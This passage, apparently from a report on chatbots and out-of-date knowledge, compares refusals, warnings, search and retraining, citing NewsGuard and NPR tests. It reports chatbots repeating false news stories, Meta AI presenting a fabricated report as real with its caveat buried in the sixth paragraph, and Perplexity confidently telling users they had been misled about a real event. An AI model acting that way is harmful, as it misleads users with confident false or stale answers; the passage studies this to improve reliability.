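These questions were hard mainly because the facts were obscure. A model can remain fully confident of an answer that has changed since its cutoff, so a good refusal index on obscure facts is weak evidence that the model will decline questions about facts that change, such as who runs PayPal.

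Chatbots now largely search instead of refusing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that chatbots declined 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of replies that repeated the false story nearly doubled, to 35%. Part of the increase comes from chatbots answering more questions. If the earlier figure was about 18%, the false share of answers given rose from about 26% to 35%, a smaller but still bad change. NPR's later test had a better result, but it used different questions and marking, so the two tests do not establish a trend.

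Unlike a refusal, a warning still leaves the user with an answer, but it is easy to miss. In NPR's test, Meta AI was asked about Ukrainian soldiers in France and presented a fabricated report as real, mentioning only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Perplexity's answer denying Maduro's capture noted that its information was from late 2025, but also told users that they had probably been misled. A warning is more useful if it comes first and states what the answer depends on, for example that a route to Kyiv assumes the airspace is open.

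### Cost, speed and remaining risk

| Repair | Cost | How soon new facts reach users | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Extra time and computing for each question | Within hours | No search, a bad source, or an old answer that wins anyway |
| Full retraining | Highest | Months | Everything after the new cutoff |
| Continued training | Lower, but recurs with every update | Weeks or months | Loss of older knowledge |
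| Refusals and warnings | Lowest | Never | Confident answers about facts that have changed |

Of these, only search can provide this morning's news, but it works better when the model has a recent cutoff. A model that already knows about Lores has no outdated name to put in its query and no old answer that conflicts with the page it finds.
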